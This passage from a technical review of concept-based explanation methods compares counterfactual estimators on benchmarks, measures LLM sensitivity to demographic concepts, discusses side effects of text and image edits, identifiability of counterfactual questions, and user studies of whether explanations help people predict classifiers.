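with the sign of the same difference in the explanation. The score is the share of signs that agree. If education raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.3 and age raises it by 0.1, estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 count as correct. This suits methods whose scores have an arbitrary scale. Estimating no effect for either change would be wrong whenever the true effects differ, so a method can score below one half.

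The table gives averages over the datasets and models. The last column applies the same idea to a ranking of concepts by overall importance.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching texts by a network trained on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Matching by predicted concept values (two versions) | 0.44–0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Matching by general text representations (two versions) | 0.49–0.51 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.69–0.73 |
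| Rewriting the text with a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Erasing the concept from activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Concept directions with Shapley values | – | – | 0.41 |

The matching methods resemble the baseline in *CEBaB*. They find the three most similar texts that have the new concept value and use the model's outputs on those texts. The best version measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label. This may give it an advantage in explaining one of the models, which is also a DeBERTa network trained on the label. Its error on that model was 0.16 and its order-faithfulness was 0.88. On GPT-4o, its error was 0.48 and its order-faithfulness was 0.70, barely better than the 0.52 and 0.68 for matching by predicted concepts.

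The method in the last row learns a direction for each concept, as TCAV does, then calculates how much each concept contributes to the model's predictive performance. Its score of 0.41 is poor, since a random ranking would put about half the pairs in the right order. Measuring contributions to predictive performance rather than causal effects may partly explain the failure.

Earlier work by Gat and others found that rewriting with a language model was the best method on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think this was because people and language models edit text in similar ways, so the benchmark rewarded imitation of human editing. On LIBERTy, the rewriting model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, didn't know the rules of the invented world and had to guess how a change in one concept would affect the others. Part of its error may therefore come from wrong guesses about nurses or applicants in that world, which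 would not matter to someone who wants only the direct effect of a concept.

The choice of prompt also put rewriting at a slight disadvantage. Toker and colleagues chose a prompt that distinguishes the causes of a concept from its consequences, and describe it as the best of four. But in their results, a prompt that lists all the concepts did better on both measures, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 instead of 0.54. The difference is too small to change the ranking of the methods.

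### Low sensitivity to demographic concepts

The same pairs of texts also show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities, which gives a number between 0 and 2. For workplace violence, they compare it with the effect on the true label in the causal model:

| Concept | Causal model | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 |
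|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Seniority | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Toker and colleagues suggest that developers trained models such as GPT-4o to give less weight to demographic information. GPT-4o's results for gender and age fit this explanation, since it responded to the department almost exactly as much as the causal model did. But GPT-4o was more sensitive to race than the causal model was, which does not fit the explanation.

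In CV screening, GPT-4o was less sensitive than the causal model to race (0.42 against 0.64), gender (0.21 against 0.37) and age (0.36 against 0.91), but also to professional certificates (0.23 against 0.60). Llama's sensitivity was about the same for every concept in this dataset, so its low values are not specific to demographics. Neither model had seen the generated data, so they had no basis for giving age as much weight as the invented rules do.

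### When an edit changes something else

Outside such a simulation, the main threat to a measured effect is a side change, meaning anything the edit alters besides the named concept. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study side changes in texts that a language model rewrites. For instance, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, even when told to change only the sentiment.

Suppose a classifier scores reviews for helpfulness. A positive tone adds 0.10 to the score, and correct spelling adds 0.15. The original review is negative and full of typing errors.

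| Version | Tone | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 0.40 |
| Rewrite | Positive | No | 0.65 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | No | 0.55 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives an effect of 0.25, when the true effect is 0.10. Reber and colleagues instead compare the first rewrite with the second. Neither contains typing errors, so this comparison gives the correct value of 0.10.

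A positive original with typing errors would score 0.50 and its negative rewrite 0.55, so this single rewrite would suggest that a positive tone lowers the score by 0.05. If half the originals were positive, the errors in the two estimates would cancel in the average. If 80% were negative, the average estimated effect would be 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.19, nearly twice the true effect.

Reber and colleagues prove that the second rewrite removes the error if the side changes don't depend on the direction of the edit and add to the score separately from the concept. They designed the method for reward models, but the reasoning applies to any classifier with a numerical output.

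The first assumption is doubtful for many image editors. Goyal and colleagues warned that a generative model may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. If it also removes the car when it removes the bicycle, editing twice doesn't help. For example, if the bicycle's true effect is 0.3 and the car's is 0.2, both comparisons give 0.5 instead of 0.3.

The classifier may also react to flaws in the edited input, and making edits more realistic only partly solves this. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's output can fluctuate even among realistic images, so a small, convincing edit may still exploit a quirk in the classifier. They value a poor image that correctly reveals the relevant feature over a good one that doesn't. Matching avoids artificial inputs by using only existing texts, but two reviews by different people differ in many ways besides the concept.

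### Placebo edits, detectors and repeated tests

A placebo edit runs the whole editing procedure without changing the concept. If asking a language model to rewrite a review in the same tone raises the score by 0.15, the procedure itself affects the score. Encoding and decoding an image without changing its code is also a placebo, and so is Goyal and colleagues' randomly assigned concept.

The two rewrites by Reber and colleagues can serve the same purpose. The second rewrite restores the original tone, so the scores should also return to their original values. When they tested this for sentiment with one reward model, the distribution of scores shifted, which showed that the rewrites had changed something besides sentiment. But the test would miss a side change that the second rewrite undoes, such as a car that the editor adds and then removes.

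Concept detectors are classifiers that check whether an edit changed anything in the input besides the intended concept. Bender and colleagues mention a measure that uses such detectors to count how many attributes of a face an edit changes. If adding glasses also changes "young" and "smiling", we can't safely credit the effect to the glasses. But a detector can miss any change that has no label, and it may have learned the same correlations as the editor. For example, a detector for "young" that relies on hair colour would report a change in age when only the hair had turned grey.

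These checks matter more as the number of inputs grows, because a larger sample makes a biased estimate look more certain. Suppose a side change alone shifts the output by 0.02 on average, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 inputs, the standard error is 0.03, so the shift would not be statistically significant. With 2,500 inputs, the standard error is 0.006, and the concept would wrongly appear to have a highly significant effect.

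Testing many concepts adds another kind of false discovery. If 20 concepts have no effect and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here means accepting a concept only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less but makes real effects harder to detect. Arcuschin and colleagues tighten their threshold this way as they test more attributes.

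The correction has to count the concepts that failed as well as those in the final explanation. This count is hard to establish when an agent revises its hypothesis after every experiment. Testing the agent's final conclusion on new inputs avoids the problem, provided the agent doesn't keep drawing new inputs until one set supports the conclusion. Tran and colleagues repeated the search from a different random seed, which checks whether the same concepts reappear. However, a side change that the editor always makes would reappear too.

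### When a counterfactual question has an answer

Even unlimited data may not determine what a classifier would have done if a concept had been different. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) defines when such a question can be answered from observations alone for a given type of model, such as models that predict from pixels. The question is answerable if any two models of that type that agree on all the observable data must also agree on the answer.

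Classifiers that work directly on images never meet this condition. In their example, a classifier labels faces as attractive or not, and the question is whether a smiling man labeled attractive would keep that label if he weren't smiling. One classifier uses the smile, while another uses some other trace in the image of whatever made him smile, such as a party in the background. If smiles and parties always occur together, the two classifiers give the same label to every photograph. But if the man weren't smiling, the first would change its label and the second would not.

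A model that predicts from named concepts can have the same problem. Suppose it labels a face attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and smiling affects how high the cheekbones look. In the data, 60% of smiling people and 30% of unsmiling people have high cheekbones. At least two causal models fit these figures:

- A person's cheekbones when smiling and when not smiling are unrelated. A smiling man with high cheekbones would then have a 30% chance of keeping them without the smile.
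- Only 60% of people can show high cheekbones at all. All of them do when they smile, and half of them do when they don't. The same man would then have a 50% chance.

The probability that he keeps the label is therefore 0.3 or 0.5, and we can't tell which from photographs, however many we have. (The paper prints 0.2 for the first case, but its probabilities give 0.3.) The uncertainty is about faces, since the classifier's rule is fully known.

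Hwang and colleagues prove that, for concept-based models, the effect of changing a concept can be determined if and only if the model uses no other concept that this one influences. The effect of smiling can therefore be determined for a model that uses smiling and gender, but not for one that also uses cheekbones, which smiling influences. For the first model, one estimates the person's gender from the photograph, sets smiling to "no" and runs the final stage. Applying the criterion requires knowing only which concepts smiling influences, not the whole causal graph. For the model with cheekbones, one can still determine the effect of fixing both the smile and the cheekbones.

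The criterion conflicts with accuracy, because the more questions a model answers, the fewer concepts it can use. Hwang and colleagues show this with images of coloured digits, in which the digit affects whether a bar appears at the top. The most accurate model used the digit, its colour and the bar, but estimates of what would happen if the digit changed were far from the truth. Dropping the bar lowered the accuracy and made the estimates correct.

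This result still allows experiments on a black-box classifier. Anyone who can edit the smile while leaving the party in the background unchanged can distinguish the two classifiers with a single picture. The theorem shows that the answer then comes from the editor's assumptions about what should change and what should stay, and more unedited photographs can't replace those assumptions.

### Whether people can use the explanation

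An effect can be correct for one set of images and misleading for another. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained the same scene classifier using two collections of photographs in which people had labelled the objects. Each explanation was a weighted sum of the labelled objects that imitated the classifier's predictions. The explanation of "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with the first collection, but consisted of a plaything and a road with the second.

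Other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of image collection. A method that labels individual units of a network gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 units examined. It labeled one unit "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. The two directions TCAV learned for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction. Differences in how often concepts appear may be part of the reason. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing images that resemble the classifier's training data.

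They also question whether a classifier can rely on concepts that are harder to recognise than the class itself. The explanation of "bathroom" named a toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. A simple model trained on a network's activations recognised each of these less reliably than the classifier recognised bathrooms. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The gap was wider for birds, with 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

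Such a low score is a reason to doubt that the classifier first finds a toilet and then infers a bathroom. But the comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while only a simple model on top of a network trained for something else was trained to recognise the concepts. A concept may also be hard to recognise in general but clear in the images where it matters.

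Ramaswamy and colleagues then gave explanations to 125 people recruited online. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in an image, and the explanation turned their answers into a score for each of four classes. A comparison group saw ten example images per class and no concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
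| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The concept explanations were hardly better than the examples and took longer. The study used only images for which the explanation would have been right if people had identified every concept correctly, so nearly all the errors came from people misjudging which concepts were present.

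The paper's claim that 32 concepts is an upper limit for people rests mainly on what participants preferred. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of them chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody tried to recognise more than 32. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

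In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find out what a classifier uses. They generated images with known biases so they could check 240 participants' answers against the truth. People who saw only images and the classifier's predictions did better than those given concept-based explanations. Counterfactual images did about as well as the plain examples overall, though they helped people identify some attributes more accurately. In the study of driving scenes, however, counterfactual images helped people find a planted fault that plain examples did not reveal. Whether an explanation helps may depend on how visible the fault is in ordinary examples.

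More recent results for text look better. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people predicted a classifier's output from concept explanations of each text. The new method, ECO-Concept, was compared with ConceptSHAP, an earlier way of discovering concepts and scoring their importance:

| Texts | ECO-Concept | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|
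| Beer reviews | 98.3% | 83.3% |
| News articles | 86.7% | 78.3% |

Participants were also more confident with ECO-Concept's explanations. But they could see the explanation while they predicted the classifier's output for the same text. An explanation that lists "good flavour" as the main reason reveals that the label is positive, even to someone who has learned nothing about the classifier.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by removing the explanations before the test. The participant first learns the task and sees which concepts matter for each class, then studies examples with the classifier's outputs, and finally predicts the outputs for new texts without help. Studies with people are too expensive to run for many methods, so *ConSim* uses language models as participants instead. With GPT-4o-mini, 24,560 versions of the experiment cost about $7.

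NMF was the best of the methods overall for finding concepts. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, scored higher on several technical measures but gave less useful concepts. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results for PCA with human participants. The rankings were also consistent across the language models that took the test.

Poché and colleagues present these simulations as a way to decide which human studies are worth paying for. A language model can keep track of a list of 32 concepts, so its score can't show where people would lose track. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests both people and language models, but it uses the reasons models write for their own answers rather than concept scores.

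Many other studies test only whether people can recognise a concept, as the StylEx study did with pairs of animations. *FaCT* (2025) showed 38 people the ten images that activated each concept most. Some questions marked the part of the image that activated the concept and others did not, and no participant saw both versions for the same concept. This design can distinguish how clear a concept is from how clearly it is presented, but it cannot show whether knowing the concept helps anyone predict the classifier.
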